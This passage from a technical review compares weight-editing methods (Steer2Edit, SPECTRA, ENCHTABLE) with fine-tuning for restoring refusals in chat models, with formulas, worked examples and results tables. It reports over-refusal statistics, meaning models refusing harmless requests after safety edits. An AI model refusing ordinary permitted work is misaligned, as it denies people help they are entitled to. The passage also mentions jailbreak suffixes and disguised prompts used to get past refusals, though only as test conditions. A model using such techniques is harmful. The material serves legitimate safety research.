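$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are settings. Components with scores smaller than $\rho\alpha$ get no edit at all.

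Putting the three parts together gives a simpler description of the whole edit. With $c$ as the length of $W^{\top}\hat v$,

$$\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\hat v\,\hat v^{\top} W$$

so the edit multiplies the component's existing output along the refusal direction by $1 + \lambda/c$ and leaves the rest of its output alone. The example below uses $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, which are within the range Sun and colleagues searched for attention heads in Llama 2-Chat. The scores and contributions are invented, and $c$ is 2.5 for every head.

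| Head | Score $g$ | Strength $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Contribution towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| C | −0.25 | −2.25 | 0.1 | −1.0 → −0.1 |

Head A falls below the threshold of 0.16, so the edit leaves its weights unchanged. The edit strengthens head B, which promotes refusal, and reduces the output of head C, which suppresses refusal, to almost zero.

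The calculation needs no gradient descent, and Sun and colleagues call the method training-free. They still had to search for good settings, testing up to 125 combinations in the first round. They ranked the candidates by how well each achieved the target behaviour on held-out data.

### What Steer2Edit gains and costs

Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat on harmful requests that two automated methods had altered to get past refusals. In the table, "ability" is the average score on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. "Over-refusal" is the share of about 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming that the model refused.

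| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| Steering while the model runs, medium strength | 60.5% | 65.8% | – |
| Steering while the model runs, high strength | 80.1% | 76.0% | – |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 66.4% | 28.0% |

At the same level of over-refusal, the edit worked much better than steering. But it lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks by about a fifth, far more than the SFT adapter did in Llama 3.1. The two studies used different models and disguised prompts, so the comparison is only rough.

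The loss of ability varies widely between models. In Llama 2-Chat 70B, refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but the school mathematics score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. In a Qwen model that also accepts images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2%, and the ability score hardly changed (76.6% to 76.0%).

### Writing a refusal direction back into a fine-tuned model

Many developers fine-tune chat models on medical, legal or financial text, which can weaken the models' refusals of harmful requests even when the text is harmless. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that repairs such models by editing at most two matrices, the attention output and the MLP output of a single layer.

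They first compute the refusal direction $r$ of the original chat model. They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model, collect the outputs of the matrix $W$, and find the directions that account for most of those outputs. A matrix $\Pi$ keeps the part of any vector that lies along these directions and removes the rest. The edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\, \Pi\, W$$

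where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the matrix used to produce the output $h$, it now produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r\cdot \Pi h)\, r$$

Apart from $\Pi$, this is the same operation as in Steer2Edit, since it scales up the layer's existing output along the refusal direction. For example, let $r = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let $\Pi$ keep everything. The layer's output then changes from (2, 1) to (3, 1) on a harmful prompt, and from (0.1, 1) to (0.15, 1) on a harmless one.

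Most of the edit's selectivity for harmful prompts probably comes from the refusal direction itself, although Chhabra and colleagues attribute it to $\Pi$. In the Llama models, $\Pi$ keeps 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 directions, so it removes only about a half or a quarter of the space. The added term also depends on a single number, $r\cdot\Pi h$. If that number is small for a harmless prompt, the edit has little effect on it, even when much of the prompt's output lies in the directions that $\Pi$ keeps.

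The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse, before and after the edit. The suffixes in the third column are text designed to prevent refusals, and Chhabra and colleagues computed new ones for the edited models. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in refusals of 1,000 ordinary harmless requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Direct requests | With a suffix | Requests in its own field | Change in over-refusal |
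|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

The Gemma finance model had lost the most and recovered nearly all of it. The three Llama models already refused every direct request, so the edit mainly made their refusals harder to bypass, though it had little effect on the Llama finance model.

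General ability scores mostly changed by no more than about two points. The Gemma finance model fell the most, from 91.0% to 86.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions. All the general scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so even that fall could be due to chance.

Chhabra and colleagues also applied Steer2Edit to the same five models and report that it raised over-refusal by 20 points on average, compared with 0.2 for SPECTRA. Sun and colleagues had found a rise of only six points, even on requests that looked more alarming. The difference may come from the fine-tuned models or from how each team set the edit's strength. Chhabra and colleagues don't report how much safer Steer2Edit made these models, so their table compares the methods only on over-refusal, not safety. Their over-refusal test was also easy, because it used ordinary requests, which seldom look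 dangerous, and left out the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and best expose over-refusal.

*ENCHTABLE* restores refusals with a much broader change. It trains a "safety vector", a set of weight changes meant to carry only safety behaviour, and adds a scaled version to the attention and MLP weights of the fine-tuned model. Unsafe responses fell from 80% to 5% in a coding model and from 47% to 4% in a mathematics model. An earlier, simpler method of adding weight changes reached 2% and 4% on the same models. The result for a medical model is unclear because the paper gives an unsafe rate of 0.2% in the text and 23.3% in a summary table.

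### How realistic the training baselines were

Sun and colleagues compare their edits with full fine-tuning and with a rank-one adapter. The adapter had almost no effect. Full fine-tuning raised refusals but often caused heavy over-refusal and a sharp fall in ability, especially in Mistral.

Both baselines were weak because they were trained only on the refusals in the small set of examples from which the steering vector was derived, with no helpful responses to harmless requests. Xue and colleagues had already shown that SFT on refusals alone can make a model refuse nearly everything. The rank-one result is also limited evidence about adapters in general, since higher-rank adapters trained on 4,000 examples worked well in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of training are most evident with as little data as the baselines had.

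The adapter study used more data, but still far less than a full recipe:

| Training data | Safety examples | General examples per safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Steer2Edit baselines | A small set of refusals | 0 |
| Adapter study, SFT and DPO with general data | About 4,000 | 3 |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 60,330 | About 34 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 14,240 | About 10 |

In its data experiment with Llama 2, Meta used at least nine helpful examples for every safety example, and average helpfulness did not meaningfully fall. The heavy losses from full training in these comparisons may therefore be largely due to small, one-sided datasets.

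Chhabra and colleagues compare SPECTRA only with other edits and steering methods. They argue that further preference training is expensive and needs safety data that developers often lack. Those are good reasons to want an edit, but they did not test whether a short round of SFT or DPO on the same fine-tuned models would have worked better.

The evidence therefore gives limited support to editing. Edits can add refusals quickly, without training data from the model's own field, and sometimes with few side effects. Nobody has yet shown that they beat well-balanced full training on all four measures.

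### Whether locating refusal shows where to edit

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact in a model did not predict where editing it worked best. Locate-then-edit methods are based on the opposite assumption, that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that produces it. Three results suggest that Hase's finding may also hold for refusal.

The clearest example comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who examined the medical version of Llama 2. The refusal direction came from layer 14 in the original chat model and from layer 13 after fine-tuning. They tried each model's direction at each layer, using a version of the edit without $\Pi$, and counted how many requests with a suffix the model did not refuse.

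| Direction | Edit at layer 13 | Edit at layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 4% | 20% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 25% | 27% |

Without any edit, the figure was 31%. The best choice combined the original model's direction with the fine-tuned model's layer.

They then asked why layer 13 needed repair. After fine-tuning, the layer's output along the refusal direction on harmful prompts was about a quarter smaller. To find the cause, they passed the fine-tuned model's activations through the layer's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The results were nearly the same, so the change in layer 13's weights had not caused the drop. Instead, the layer was receiving a weaker signal from earlier layers. Editing layer 13 was still the best repair in this model, and it worked by amplifying what was left of that signal.

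The second result is that two studies differ on whether attention or MLP weights matter more for refusal. When Zong and colleagues transplanted weights between models, MLP weights carried most of the refusal that transferred. Sun and colleagues found that their best edits for refusal were mainly to a few attention heads, mostly in later layers. This is partly because they set a lower threshold for editing attention heads. In Llama 2-Chat, the minimum score was between 0.11 and 0.22 for an attention head and between 0.25 and 0.50 for an MLP neuron, depending on the settings. But when they edited only one kind of component at a time and varied the strength, attention edits still raised refusals more and reduced ability less.

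Both findings can be true, because a transplant can only identify weights that training changed, while an edit can use any weight that affects the output. An attention head that passes on a signal built by many MLPs could be a good place to amplify refusal even if safety training never changed that head.

In the third result, Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, to edit one MLP matrix in layer 10 of Llama 2-Chat. This layer is a third of the way through the network, within the block of layers that ranked first in the transplant searches. Refusals rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that refusal is too widely distributed for a one-layer edit, but SPECTRA changed refusals substantially by editing one layer. AlphaEdit also forces the edit to leave activations on harmless prompts unchanged, which may have kept it from having much effect.

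Choosing the right components is also not enough by itself. In one test, Sun and colleagues edited the same number of top-scoring components in Llama 2-Chat but replaced their formula for edit strength with a simple cut-off. The model then refused 41% of harmful requests, fewer than before the edit, compared with 88% under the full method. When they edited every component instead, the model refused only 0.05% of harmful requests and its ability score fell to 6%. The total change may have been too large, so this result doesn't show that a gentler edit to every component would fail.

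None of this matches the test that Hase and colleagues ran on facts. Matching it for refusal would mean scoring every layer by how much it contributes, editing each layer in turn with the same method and total strength, and checking whether the scores predict the gains. Editing randomly chosen heads as a control would show how much of Steer2Edit's success depends on the choice of components.

### What happens to an edit after further training

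An edit's effect may not survive further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found that a behaviour changed by an edit can return after ordinary later training even though the edited weights barely move back. They did not test edits that add refusals, but their finding means that checking whether the edited weights are still in place can't show whether the edit still works. Similarly, the medical Llama 2 model's refusals weakened through changes in earlier layers, while the weights at layer 13 functioned almost as before.

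Adapters let a developer handle repeated training differently, by training a new one whenever testers find new weaknesses. The adapter study simulated this by splitting the 15 styles of harmful prompt into three groups and adding one group per round. In Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe responses to WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5% over the three rounds, while the knowledge score stayed within a point of its starting value. Full-parameter DPO on the same groups ended at 8.7% unsafe and lowered the knowledge score from 54.5% to 44.7%.

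The adapters in that comparison were trained with SFT, while the full-parameter runs used DPO. SFT on these prompts lowered unsafe responses more than DPO did, with or without an adapter, so some of the adapters' advantage comes from SFT. Each round of the experiment also adds only more safety data, so it doesn't show whether an adapter's refusals would survive later training on medicine, law or finance, the kind of training in which the models that SPECTRA repaired had lost theirs.
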